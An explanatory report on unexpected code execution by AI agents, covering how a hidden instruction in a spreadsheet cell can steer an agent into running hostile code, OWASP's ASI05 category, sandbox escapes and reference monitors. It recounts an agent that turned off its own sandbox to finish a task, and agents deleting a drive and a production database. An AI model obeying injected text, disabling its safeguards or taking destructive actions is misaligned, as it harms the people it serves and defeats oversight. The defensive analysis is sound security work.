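# Unexpected code execution by AI agents and who is responsible for containing it

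## How an agent comes to run code

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that acts on the model's replies. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that directs its own steps and tool use instead of following a fixed script. Many of those steps involve code. To compare prices across ten thousand rows or repair a broken website, an agent usually writes a short program, which a computer then runs.

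The model writes that program based on everything in its prompt, which may include text by people the agent's owner has never met. Someone who controls such text can therefore influence which commands run. When code runs through an agent and the operator never intended to allow it, this is called unexpected code execution. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, includes it in its list of agent risks. There is some dispute about who should contain such code, and the answer depends on what each part of the system does and who controls it.

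### The parts and who controls them

A model on its own only produces text. Everything else that an agent appears to do happens in the software and machines around it.

| Part | What it is | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The system that reads a prompt and produces a reply | The model developer |
| Agent runtime | The software that builds the prompts, reads the replies and carries out the tool calls | The framework author, who writes and maintains it; the deployer configures it |
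| Tool call | A structured request from the model for the runtime to do something, such as run a command | The model produces it, in a format that the tool's author sets |
| Sandbox | An environment that limits what code inside it can read, change, contact and consume | The sandbox provider, who builds or operates it |
| Host | The machine and operating system on which a sandbox runs | Whoever operates the sandbox: a cloud company, or the deployer |
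| Deployment infrastructure | All the machines, operating systems, networks, identity systems and sandboxes on which the agent and its code run | The deployer, often on rented equipment |

The deployer is the organisation or person who puts the agent to work and chooses its permissions. One company or person can fill several of these roles. Anthropic supplies the model, the runtime and the sandbox for its claude.ai chat service. A programmer who runs an open-source framework on her own laptop is the deployer and also, whether or not she realises it, the person in charge of the host.

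Writers use these names differently, and "harness" is the least consistent. Red Hat, the enterprise software company, lists the layers from the outside in as infrastructure, sandbox, harness, runtime and model, and says that "each layer has a different owner". Its harness is the instruction files, custom tools and test suites that a team adds to make an agent work better. Its runtime is the engine that drives the loop, such as Claude Code or Goose. Red Hat separates the two because a team can keep improving its instructions and tests but mostly uses the engine as supplied. In OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, by contrast, the harness is the control layer that handles the loop, model calls, tool-call routing and approvals. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the word in nearly the same sense as OpenAI, while the company's policy post uses it for the instructions and guardrails under which a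 model operates.

Here "agent runtime" means the software that drives the agent's loop, which OpenAI and Anthropic's engineers call the harness. Instruction files and similar files count as the deployer's configuration of the runtime. The sandbox counts as part of the deployment infrastructure, though Red Hat treats it as a separate layer.

### A spreadsheet arrives

Suppose that a wholesale company has an agent for questions about its suppliers. An employee uploads a spreadsheet that a supplier has sent, with a year of orders in it, and asks which products rose most in price. Events then run in this order:

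1. The runtime builds a prompt. It contains the company's standing instructions, the employee's question, a note that a file has arrived, and a description of each available tool, one of which runs Python.
2. The model replies with a tool call. The call names the Python tool and carries a few lines of code that open the file and print the column headings and the first twenty rows.
3. The runtime takes the code out of the reply and passes it to an interpreter, the program that carries out Python instructions.
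4. The interpreter runs the code and produces its output, in this case the headings and rows.
5. The runtime adds that output to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model.
6. The model, which now has the layout of the file in its prompt, replies with a second tool call, this time with code that compares the prices. The cycle repeats until the model answers in ordinary prose.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Each reply from Claude includes a reason for stopping. If the reason is that the model has requested a tool, the runtime runs the tool and continues the conversation. It repeats this until a reply stops for any other reason. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* describes a model that rewrites and reruns faulty code until it succeeds, so one question from the employee may lead to many runs, and she may read none of the code.

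The steps are the same whoever owns the machine, but the owner depends on the kind of tool. The customer's application runs the tools that the customer defines, as well as some standard tools, such as the shell, for which Anthropic publishes only the request format. For web search and hosted code execution, Anthropic's servers run the operation, and the customer's application normally just receives the result. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* covers almost exactly the spreadsheet case. The customer uploads a CSV or Excel file, Claude writes Python, and the code runs in a Linux container with one processor, 5 GiB of memory and no internet access. The same model can therefore write the same code for two customers who ask the same question, with the code running on Anthropic's equipment for one and on a server in the other's office.

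### A cell that gives an order

Suppose one cell, in a comments column on row 14, contains a sentence in white type on a white background, so the employee does not see it. The sentence is an instruction to any AI system that processes the file to run another command before it finishes.

That sentence has no effect while the file sits in storage, or when the Python code opens the file, because the interpreter treats the contents of a cell as a string of characters. It can affect the model once the code prints the first twenty rows and the runtime adds them to the conversation. The model then produces its next reply from a single text that contains the supplier's sentence, the company's instructions and the employee's question. If the model follows the sentence, its next tool call contains the requested command, quite possibly alongside a genuine price comparison. The runtime passes the code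 to the interpreter as before, and the interpreter runs it.

Text from a cell becomes a command when the model makes it the contents of a tool call in its reply. The command has no effect on any machine until the runtime passes that call on.

Whether the sentence reaches the model depends on what the program prints. If the first program had printed only the headings and some totals, row 14 would not have entered the prompt. A deployer cannot count on that, because the model determines what is printed, and an analyst would normally start by looking at the first few rows.

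This is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. In the direct form, an adversarial user types the instruction. The spreadsheet is an example of the indirect form, which Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, where text on a web page that was invisible to the reader could steer the assistant beside it. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) attributes the problem to a mismatch of authority, in which an outside source with no right to direct an agent influences what it does while it works on a user's legitimate task. The most similar older attack is SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a web form. Databases have a dependable remedy, a way of submitting queries that keeps the visitor's input from being treated as an instruction.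 In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never have one, because they don't separate data from instructions and only predict what comes next from the text so far.

How often these attacks succeed depends heavily on the model and the test. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites work by Maloyan and colleagues in which attacks on commercial coding agents succeeded 50 to 80% of the time. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports far lower rates for Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, about 0.1% for a single attempt and 5 to 6% after a hundred attempts that adapt to the model's responses. The tests differ, and Anthropic is reporting on its own product, so the gap proves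 little. The hundred-attempt rate is perhaps more useful to a deployer, because a malicious supplier can send more than one file.

A case similar to the spreadsheet one has already occurred in a shipped product. Anthropic describes a report from outside the company about Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. A file in the user's working folder contained hidden instructions, and Claude followed them, reading other files in the folder and uploading them to an account the attacker controlled.

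Remote code execution (RCE), an older term from ordinary software security, means that an outsider gets code of their choice to run on someone else's machine. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* explains that "remote" refers to the attacker's location; the code itself may run locally, for instance after the victim opens a file. In conventional software, RCE depends on a defect, such as a program that mishandles its memory or passes a stranger's input to a command line. An agent with a Python tool needs no such defect, because the tool is designed to run code that arrives as text. The survey describes a case in which text planted in project files, including the documentation of third-party packages, led the coding assistant GitHub Copilot to run arbitrary shell commands during routine work.

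Greshake and colleagues likened processing retrieved text to executing arbitrary code. The analogy is fair, but prompt injection can lead to RCE only if there is an interpreter at the end of the chain. In David C's example, an agent that screens job applications and has no tool for running code can still approve a candidate because of a hidden line in a CV.

### Where the interpreter sits

"The runtime passes the code to an interpreter" leaves open where that interpreter is, and there are three usual answers.

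Many agent runtimes are Python programs and can run the model's Python code inside their own process. Hugging Face's *Python code executors* documents the executors in smolagents, the company's agent framework, including a local one that works this way. The local executor checks the code and restricts what it may use, but INCIBE's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, records a flaw in smolagents 1.14.0 that let code bypass those restrictions and reach the host.

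The runtime can also start a sandbox on the same machine and run the code there. Smolagents can use a local Docker container, a common way of packaging a program with its own view of the file system. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses operating system facilities, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Cowork boots an entire virtual machine on the user's desktop. In each case, the code can run without the spreadsheet leaving the employee's computer, and it can access whichever folders the sandbox exposes.

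The remaining option is a remote sandbox. The runtime must send both the code and the spreadsheet over a network to another machine. Claude.ai works this way, using containers on Anthropic's own infrastructure. Hugging Face offers smolagents users the same arrangement through E2B, a company that rents out cloud sandboxes.

A framework may support several execution environments. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, the configuration of each run determines whether code runs in a local workspace, in a Docker container or with a hosted provider. The agent's definition stays the same in each case, so someone who reads only the definition can't tell where the code will run.

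Where to put the runtime is a separate choice. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, runtimes often share a container with the files they work on. Anthropic first built its hosted service, Managed Agents, this way, but later moved the runtime out of the container. The runtime now calls the container like any other tool, sending a name and an input and getting text back. Cowork changed similarly. Its loop originally ran inside the virtual machine, so the whole product stopped working whenever the machine failed to start.

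Red Hat studied more than twenty sandboxing products and sorts them by what goes inside the sandbox and who runs the rest. Some enclose the whole agent, including its runtime. In others, a platform runs the agent's loop and sends each piece of work to a disposable sandbox, either in the platform's cloud or on the customer's premises. In some frameworks, the developer's own program runs the loop unconfined, and only the code that the model writes goes to a sandbox, which the developer must connect and manage. These arrangements can split a single tool call between companies. If the wholesaler used Managed Agents with its own sandbox, Anthropic's servers would produce and route the call that row 14 prompted, and the command would run on the wholesaler's hardware.

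## What counts as unexpected code execution

Unexpected code execution is item ASI05 in the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, a list of risks that OWASP (2025) compiled with more than 100 specialists and published in December 2025. Other items cover hijacked goals, misused tools and compromised suppliers, so one incident often fits several items.

### OWASP's category

John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, describes ASI05 in *Agentic Security* (2026) as unsafe code generation, deserialisation or shell execution triggered by crafted prompts or poisoned inputs. Will Velida, a software developer who applied the category to his own project, writes in *Preventing Unexpected Code Execution in AI Agents* that it concerns "unexpected or adversarial" execution that leads to a compromised host or container, sandbox escape, or persistence, where an attacker's code remains after the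 task through which it entered has ended. He writes that these outcomes need "host and runtime-specific mitigations" beyond the ordinary controls on tool use.

The two versions differ on whether to count a hostile command that runs inside a sandbox and achieves nothing. Sotiropoulos's description covers it, but Velida's arguably doesn't, because it depends on the outcome. The broader version is more useful to a defender, who will want to know that someone else's command ran, even if it had no effect.

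Velida's phrase about mitigations mentions the runtime as well as the host, so ASI05 may not be only a problem for whoever runs the machines, even though a compromised host looks like an infrastructure failure. The phrase alone is weak evidence, because "runtime" might here mean the software that runs containers. The mitigations are better evidence. Velida quotes seven guidelines from OWASP, none of which names a responsible party, so the last column below is an inference from who controls each part of the system.

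| Guideline | What OWASP asks for | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Output handling | Validate inputs and encode outputs, to clean up what the model generates before anything uses it | Framework author and tool authors |
| Access to production | Keep agents from acting directly on live systems; test generated software before release, including with hostile inputs | Deployer |
| Eval | Ban `eval`, a function that runs a string of text as code; require safe interpreters; track untrusted data through generated code | Framework author and tool authors |
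| Execution environment | Never run as root, the all-powerful administrator account; use containers with strict limits, including on network access; block packages with known flaws; confine file access to a working directory | Sandbox provider and deployer |
| Architecture | Give each session its own environment and the fewest permissions it needs; deny access when something fails; put a check between writing code and running it | Sandbox provider for the environments, framework author for the check |
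| Approvals | Require a person's approval for runs with elevated rights; keep a version-controlled list of what may run automatically | Framework author builds the mechanism, deployer sets the rules |
| Analysis and monitoring | Scan code before it runs and monitor it afterwards; watch for signs of prompt injection; log everything | Framework author before the run, whoever operates the sandbox during it |

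Only the guideline on the execution environment is mainly about infrastructure. A sandbox receives code that is ready to run, and has no means of getting a person's approval or identifying which web page influenced the model. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises ASI05 as unsafe code that runs "without proper isolation or review". This fairly separates isolation, which the sandbox provides, from review, which has to happen before the code reaches the sandbox.

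Some of the guidelines, such as tracking untrusted data, are hard to carry out. Tracking works well in conventional software, where a program can mark a value as untrusted and follow it from one function to the next. But once a supplier's text is in a prompt, any part of the model's reply may depend on it. A strict tracker would therefore mark every later command as untrusted, and the agent could hardly do any work.

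Watching for prompt injection has a similar weakness. Velida's sample code searches the user's message for phrases such as "ignore previous". It would miss an instruction in a spreadsheet, because the spreadsheet's contents arrive in a tool's output. An attacker can also use different words.

### Unexpected to whom

Neither the user's expectations nor the framework author's are a good test of whether code execution is unexpected. An employee who asks a question about a spreadsheet doesn't read the Python that the model writes, and most of it would surprise her, including the lines that answer her question. Someone who publishes a tool for running arbitrary commands should expect it to run any command, so by that person's expectations nothing would count as unexpected.

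*OWASP ASI05 Explained*, by the software security auditing firm Zealynx, applies the category to code that "the operator never intended to authorise", where the operator is the deployer. This is the best available answer, though a deployer's intentions can be vague. Someone who gives an agent a shell has technically permitted every command and has probably never thought about most of them. But the deployer has decided, at least roughly, whose requests the agent should serve, what the work is, and which files, accounts and machines the work involves. Code is unexpected if it falls outside those decisions.

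An operating system can check whether a process may open a file, but not whether the deployer would have wanted it opened for this purpose. Someone has to turn the deployer's intention into permissions, and if the permissions allow more than the deployer intended, unexpected code can run without breaking any rule. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes this problem for agents in general, in which a system can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a person would be unlikely to approve.

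### Three failures with different owners

Microsoft summarizes ASI05 as "unintended execution, compromise, or escape". This covers at least three failures, and a party able to prevent one often cannot prevent another.

In the simplest case, hostile code runs in an interpreter that the deployer installed on purpose. The spreadsheet example is such a case, and there is no defect to patch. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied attacks on agents built with two popular frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen. It attributed the risk to language models' limited resistance to prompt injection and to misconfigured or vulnerable tools, and stressed that neither framework was inherently vulnerable.

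The model developer can make this failure rarer by training the model to resist injected instructions, and the framework author can do so by adding a scan or a request for approval before each run. Only the deployer can rule it out, by not giving the agent an interpreter. Microsoft promotes Copilot Studio, its product for building agents, partly on the grounds that agents there use predefined actions and connectors, which limits their exposure to arbitrary code. Such agents are less flexible, because they can do a task like comparing ten thousand prices only if somebody has already built an action for it. A sandbox provider can only limit the damage, because a sandbox is meant to run code and can't prevent hostile code from running in a permitted interpreter.

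Code can also run through parts of a program that nobody meant to be an interpreter. A programmer may use `eval` to work out a sum in a text field, but `eval` will also run any other code in the field. Deserialisation, which rebuilds a program's objects from stored data, is dangerous when the data format can specify code to run during the rebuilding. Some template engines, which fill the gaps in a prepared text, also evaluate expressions they find there. A course on agent security by the security company Snyk lists expression evaluation and deserialisation alongside shell commands, package installation and generated code as ways in which untrusted text can turn into actions. Distinguishing between these helps in working out who is responsible, because a deployer knows that a shell runs commands but has no reason to suspect that a tool for looking up dates could run code.

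The component's author is responsible for prevention here, whether they wrote the framework or a single tool. For example, Velida's Biotrackr, a chat agent that answers questions about his health data, has twelve read-only tools and no interpreter or shell. The model still supplies each tool's arguments, so Velida treats them as untrusted. A tool that takes a date rejects anything else, and his tests check this with database commands and injected instructions. His database queries keep values separate from commands, which is the remedy for SQL injection.

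Responsibility is harder to assign when code execution results from a combination of tools. Zealynx's definition of ASI05 includes chaining individually safe tools so that together they run a command. Suppose one tool saves files to a folder and another program automatically runs any script it finds there. Each author can inspect their own work and find nothing wrong. The deployer who connected the two is often the only person who can notice the problem. Zealynx counts at least five critical ASI05 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 2026 in software for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

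The remaining failure is an escape, in which code meant for a sandbox affects the host. The deployer has often assumed that the code may be hostile, so whether the sandbox holds matters more than what the model wrote. A recent example involves Pyodide, a version of Python that runs inside JavaScript environments such as web browsers. Developers can block the Python modules that reach the operating system and treat what is left as a sandbox. According to eSecurity Planet's *DEF CON 34*, named after the August 2026 security conference, researchers tested seven products that did this and in every one found a way from the restricted Python into the surrounding JavaScript program. The findings led to four entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, with severity scores between 8.3 and 9.9 out of 10.

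The cause was a misunderstanding of what WebAssembly, on which Pyodide runs, protects. It guards its own memory but doesn't stop code from using whatever the surrounding program makes available. The product developers controlled that program, so they could have blocked the access. In other escapes, the fault may lie with a sandbox provider whose boundary is flawed, or with a deployer who misconfigured a sound one. If the framework supplies its own restricted interpreter, as smolagents does, the framework author is also the sandbox provider and has the duties of both.

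### Prompt injection, tool misuse and compromised suppliers

Prompt injection can cause unexpected code execution, but each also occurs without the other. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) cites EchoLeak as a real case of hijacked goals, in which hidden text in an email led Microsoft's Copilot to leak data. The attacker didn't need to run any code, because the assistant could already read the victim's mail. A model can also write dangerous code with no attacker present. *OWASP ASI05*, a glossary entry by the security vendor PointGuard AI, lists generated code that looks legitimate but contains malicious logic as one pattern of unexpected code execution. If a developer releases that code without reading it, it may first run months later on a server with no agent. A sandbox around the agent wouldn't help then, but the pre-release tests OWASP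 recommends might.

Tool misuse, item ASI02, is harder to separate from unexpected code execution. Galileo's *OWASP ASI02* describes an agent that stays within its authorised privileges but uses a legitimate tool unsafely, for example to delete valuable data. In Sotiropoulos's example, an attacker's text leads an agent to treat current records as old. The agent then deletes them with a tool meant for clearing out old records and emails the details to an outsider. Tool developers had written each of these operations in advance.

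A shell, however, is also a legitimate tool, so a hostile shell command fits both categories. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a companion guide to threats, discusses code generation as an area of tool misuse that needs more attention, while the Top 10 gives it a separate entry. A workable test is whether the attacker selects from operations that somebody designed or can write new ones. A deployer can review a fixed set of operations and remove the dangerous ones, but nobody can list everything a Python interpreter might do, so ASI05 needs controls on the surrounding environment as well as on the tool.

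Supply-chain compromise, item ASI04, covers hostile material that arrives through a trusted component. An attacker tampers with a package, plugin or tool, which the deployer then installs. Its code may run as soon as it is installed, even if no model reads it. The publisher can prevent this by controlling who may change the software, and the deployer can reduce the risk by accepting only signed components and fixed versions.

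One incident can fit several of these categories. In July 2025 someone altered the code of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, through a known issue in two open-source repositories. According to Fortune (2025), the tampered version passed Amazon's verification and was publicly available for two days. Amazon told the magazine that no customer resources were affected. Fortune presents the incident as a demonstration of prompt injection, while Sotiropoulos and colleagues use it as their example of tool misuse. The altered extension was also a supply-chain compromise, and the commands would have counted as unexpected code execution if they had run as intended. The supply-chain compromise matters most for assigning responsibility here, because Amazon was the party that could have stopped the tampered version before any customer installed it.

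### A script that the user asked for

Suppose an employee tells the wholesaler's agent to write and run a program that erases a colleague's sales records. She expects the code to run but the company doesn't, so by the deployer's standard the execution is unexpected and the user is the attacker. If the agent has the right to erase the records and she doesn't, the agent is also what OWASP's guide calls a confused deputy, meaning that it has more privileges than the user and the user can trick it into misusing them. OWASP's remedy is to check whether the person making the request has permission for the action.

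Someone who runs an agent she set up herself on her own laptop is both user and deployer. A script that she requests and understands may be harmful or illegal, but it isn't unexpected, so ASI05 is the wrong category for it. The model developer's acceptable use rules and the law apply instead.

The operator of a public service that runs code for strangers intends to run programs it has never seen, so a malicious script inside a customer's container is normal. If the script reaches the host or another customer's files, it has done something the operator did not mean to allow.

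### A destructive command written by mistake

In December 2025 a developer asked Google's AI coding assistant to clear a project's cache, and the agent deleted the contents of a whole drive. *OWASP ASI02*, a guide by the security vendor Adversa AI, gives this as a case of tool misuse and notes that no attacker was involved. Sotiropoulos uses a similar accident as his example of yet another category, ASI10 (rogue agents). An agent on Replit, a service for building software with AI, generated a maintenance task that nobody had requested and ran a command that deleted a production database.

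Whether such accidents count as unexpected code execution depends on the definition. Zealynx's definition requires an attacker to have influenced the code, which excludes both accidents. Velida's phrase "unexpected or adversarial" could include mistakes, and neither deployer intended to allow the deletion, so this report counts both as unexpected code execution in the ordinary sense of the words.

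The choice of heading makes little practical difference, because the same controls apply. An agent confined to its project folder can't erase the rest of the drive, and an agent without access to live systems can't delete a production database, whether the command came from a misunderstanding or a hostile web page. Injection filters would not have helped in these two cases, because there was no injected text to find.

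### Auto-GPT in 2023

Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite Auto-GPT, one of the first widely used open-source agents, as their example of ASI05. The security firm Positive Security demonstrated the problem in 2023. In Sotiropoulos's account, the agent received a routine task that involved reading a web page an attacker controlled. The page contained instructions to download and run a script, which the agent followed inside a Docker container. The attacker's commands then escaped the container through misconfigurations and ran on the host.

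The case involves two separate failures. The first, much like the spreadsheet case, was prompt injection followed by hostile code running in a permitted interpreter. A model more resistant to injection might have ignored the page, and if the runtime had asked for approval, a person who read the request carefully might have refused it. The second failure was the script's escape to the host. Sotiropoulos blames misconfiguration, so the responsible party was whoever chose the container's settings. With an open-source agent, that may be the project that ships a default configuration or the person who changes it at home. Correct settings would have kept the script off the host, but they wouldn't have stopped it from running.

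## The argument for containing code outside the agent runtime

In the Auto-GPT case, the container was the only safeguard that did not depend on a model or a person judging a text correctly. The argument for relying on safeguards of that sort, and not on the agent runtime, has four premises:

1. A useful coding or data agent has to run code that nobody has reviewed.
2. No check on prompts or code reliably separates hostile instructions from legitimate ones.
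3. Code can alter a check that shares its process or its privileges.
4. An operating system or a hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, enforces its limits whatever the model decides.

If these premises are true, the limits on the code have to come from outside the runtime. But each premise needs some qualification, which affects how useful the conclusion is.

### Code that nobody has reviewed

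A deployer can avoid the problem by giving the agent a fixed set of operations and no interpreter. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) considered a similar option for the US Air Force's shared computers. It concluded that existing machines could serve users with different security clearances if those users could only submit queries and not write programs. Even then, Anderson noted in the second volume, a hostile user could look for flaws by sending nonsensical commands or interrupting the machine at odd moments. The larger difficulty was that every system his panel examined had to let at least some users write programs.

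Data agents have the same difficulty, because nobody can build an operation in advance for every question an employee might ask. A company that asks only one question should build an operation for it and leave out the interpreter, in which case the rest of this argument doesn't apply to it.

The wholesale company could also keep the interpreter and have someone read every program before it runs. If a question takes twenty runs and a careful reading takes three minutes, the employee spends an hour reading Python, which is as long as the spreadsheet work would have taken, and she may not know Python. An automatic reviewer is faster but has the same limits as other checks on code. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), which describes a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, starts from a similar conflict, that coding agents are untrusted components yet need autonomy on the machines where they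 run.

### Checks on prompts

The model receives the company's instructions and the supplier's comment on row 14 as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. The runtime can put markers around the spreadsheet's contents, but the markers are also tokens, and training gives the model at most a tendency to treat the text between them differently.

David C groups the current defences into detecting injection attempts, training models to put instructions ahead of anything in the data, and marking which text is data. These make attacks harder, and he cites work by Microsoft that showed this for marking.

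Anthropic reports low success rates for these attacks, but better training may not eliminate them, partly because hostile and legitimate text can be identical. "Send this file to the accountants" is an ordinary request when it comes from the employee and an attack when it comes from row 14. The runtime records which text came from a tool, and it could tell the model to ignore any instructions in that text. But a programmer who asks a coding agent to set up a project wants it to follow the installation instructions in the project's files, which also come from a stranger.

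David C advises putting more weight on deterministic safeguards, which contain no language model and limit what the system can do. These still work after an injection has succeeded.

### Checks on code

A check on the code comes later in the chain and has more information to use, because a program's meaning doesn't depend on how a model interprets it. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, limits what such a check can do. It covers any property of what programs do when they run that some programs have and others lack, such as never deleting a file. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has that property.

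The proof shows that a perfect checker would also solve the halting problem, the problem of telling whether any given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program. Given any program M, one can write a new program that first runs M with no outside effects and then deletes a file. The new program deletes the file only if M finishes, so a checker that was always right about file deletion would reveal whether M finishes. Rice's original theorem concerns the results programs return. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) restates it for the actions programs perform, because a program can do harm without returning a result.

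*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that tests even numbers above two in turn and performs a forbidden operation only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture holds that no such number exists, but mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it, so nobody can currently certify the program as safe. Pérez-Acle ran it for up to a million steps without a forbidden operation, but that does not show that the next step would be safe.

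A checker can work within the theorem by refusing everything that it cannot prove safe. Linux does this with eBPF, a way of loading small programs into the operating system. Pérez-Acle classes the eBPF verifier as this kind of checker, which turns away some safe programs as a result. Applied to an agent's code, such a checker would refuse a lot of ordinary Python.

If a time limit stops a program after a minute, a checker can run it for that minute to see what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is never wrong must take about that long on some programs. But a checker that runs a hostile program needs a sandbox to run it in.

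The theorem also sets no minimum for a checker's average error, as Amer and colleagues point out, so it doesn't show that checkers are often wrong. For any pattern of ordinary use, some finite list of outputs covers nearly everything the model will produce. A guard that passed only the harmless items on that list would block everything harmful and seldom block anything legitimate. No single algorithm can produce such guards for every list, but a particular guard may well exist.

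Pérez-Acle's simulations are consistent with this. He generated 2.2 million random short programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an eight-step trial run wrongly passed 30% of the unsafe ones, while a 128-step run missed none at any program length. He then wrote a generator that takes a checker's code and produces a program designed to defeat it. Every checker that took a shortcut, including one that scanned the program's text for the forbidden operation, failed on the program written against it at all eight time limits. Only the checker that ran each program for the full time got them all right. The percentages don't carry over to agents, because random instructions are not much like the code a model writes, but the contrast between random programs and programs built to deceive probably applies to them.

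Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected loss from attacks. If an attacker makes a fraction α of all uses, gets something harmful past the guard with probability σ, and causes a loss of at least λ each time it succeeds, then the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ. This bound doesn't depend on the guard's accuracy on ordinary traffic.

The premise therefore holds in a narrower form. Checks on prompts and code can be accurate in normal use, but nobody can rely on them against a person who writes inputs to evade them. Rice's theorem supports only the part about code. Amer and colleagues warn that their proofs assume an idealised recipient that runs every encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory, and that an agent that reads documents does not meet this assumption. The case against relying on prompt filters comes from how models work and from testing.

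### Checks that share a process with the code

A process is a running program together with the memory and permissions the operating system has given it. Code inside a process can normally read and change anything in that memory. If the runtime executes the model's Python in its own process, hostile code shares memory with the list of forbidden functions, the record of approvals and the log. Python makes this worse than some languages would, because it lets a running program inspect and replace its own parts.

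Moving the check to another process is not enough if both processes run under the same account, since the code may then be able to edit the check's settings or shut it down. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, cites a case published by the company Ona (CoSAI, 2026). Claude Code got around a list of forbidden programs by reaching one of them through another path. When the operating system's sandbox blocked that path, the agent turned the sandbox off and continued with its task. Whoever set up the sandbox had left the agent able to disable it.

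Restricted interpreters are meant to make a shared process safe by allowing only part of the language. RestrictedPython is a well-established one, and the website software Plone uses it for scripts that people add through a management page. According to Plone's *Sandboxing and RestrictedPython*, Plone compiles these scripts specially, limits the language they can use, and checks every function call against a security manager.

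RestrictedPython's maintainers write that it "is not a sandbox system or a secured environment", though it helps developers define a trusted environment for running untrusted code. Its documentation adds that the compiling step alone is "not sufficient as a sandbox environment", because all calls to libraries remain available. Someone therefore has to decide which libraries to allow. *About RestrictedPython*, a guide for Plone users, explains that nobody can vet the whole Python library for safety, so Plone permits a few modules, such as those for mathematics and random numbers, and blocks the rest.

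A language can sometimes serve as a boundary. Prasakis counts the Java virtual machine and WebAssembly as established forms of isolation, and Anderson thought a software interpreter might be enough as the security mechanism of a query system. Python Wiki's *Sandboxed Python* suggests RestrictedPython when the untrusted code has a strictly defined job.

A data agent's job is open-ended, so it needs libraries for reading spreadsheets, handling dates and drawing charts. Many of these are partly written in other languages, and each adds code that the restricted interpreter's author hasn't examined. The flaw in smolagents' local executor and the seven products that relied on Pyodide show how security boundaries of this kind fail. A small language with a short list of operations may contain the code it runs, but general-purpose Python in the runtime's own process is a poor place to put a security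 boundary.

### Limits that the operating system enforces

A program can open a file or a network connection only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which checks the request against the permissions of the process. To protect these checks, the processor runs ordinary programs in a mode that keeps them out of the kernel's memory. Similarly, each virtual machine has its own kernel, and a hypervisor beneath it controls access to the real hardware.

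Suppose a supplier's sentence in row 14 of a spreadsheet leads the model to write code that sends the spreadsheet to a stranger, but the sandbox has no network access. When the interpreter runs the code, the kernel blocks the connection regardless of what the sentence says, so rewording it wouldn't help the attacker.

Anderson's panel chose this arrangement to guard against what it called the malicious user, someone with legitimate access to a shared computer who writes programs to take control of it. Code that a model writes under a stranger's influence is in much the same position. The panel proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use other programs, data or devices against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the monitor, which also show how a check in the runtime differs from one in the operating system.

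| Requirement | Anderson's reason | A check in the agent runtime | A kernel or hypervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always invoked | Programs exempt from the check become part of the security mechanism and need the same scrutiny | Covers tool calls, but not what the code does once it is running | Covers the code's requests for files, network connections and devices |
| Tamper-proof | If a program can change the check, its results mean nothing | Fails if the code shares the check's process or can change its settings | The processor keeps ordinary code out |
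| Verifiable, meaning small enough for complete analysis and testing | Otherwise nobody can know that the check works in every case | Possible for a simple rule, not for a filter that is itself a language model | Very hard for a full operating system, easier for a small hypervisor |

Anderson used the requirements to fault the commercial systems of his day. His example was a Honeywell machine whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended that protection whenever the operating system acted on a user's behalf. The check was therefore not always invoked. The operating system also had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which he considered far too many to analyse. The Linux kernel now has tens of millions of lines of code. Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, so they depend on code that nobody has verified in Anderson's sense.

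CoSAI applies the same concept to agents. It writes that "[i]solation must be independently enforced, not agent-enforced," and that the reference monitor has to be outside the agent's reach. It argues that an agent that can reason about its sandbox can look for ways around it, even if nobody has told it to and it is only trying to finish its task.

This arrangement also avoids the difficulty with Rice's theorem. Whether a program will ever open a network connection is undecidable in general, but it is simple to check whether the program is trying to open one now. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can stop every harmful action and nothing else if someone has named the harmful actions and the monitor can observe and stop each one. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) recounts Schneider's earlier finding that monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that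 some specified bad thing never happens. A monitor can therefore enforce "never write outside this folder" but not "answer the employee's question eventually."

Somebody also has to write the rules correctly. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on tool-using agents, shows that an enforcement mechanism can be constructed from a suitable policy. Analysing an arbitrary policy is harder, because if the policy language is rich enough, no algorithm can always tell whether a policy forbids anything at all. A deployer is better off with a short list of folders and addresses than with an elaborate set of conditions.

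### Ten thousand hostile inputs

A filter and a sandbox together are much stronger than either alone. Suppose that the wholesale company's agent receives 10,000 hostile inputs in a year, that a filter lets 1% of them through, and that 0.1% of those go on to defeat the sandbox. The figures are invented, but the calculation is the usual one for layered defences:

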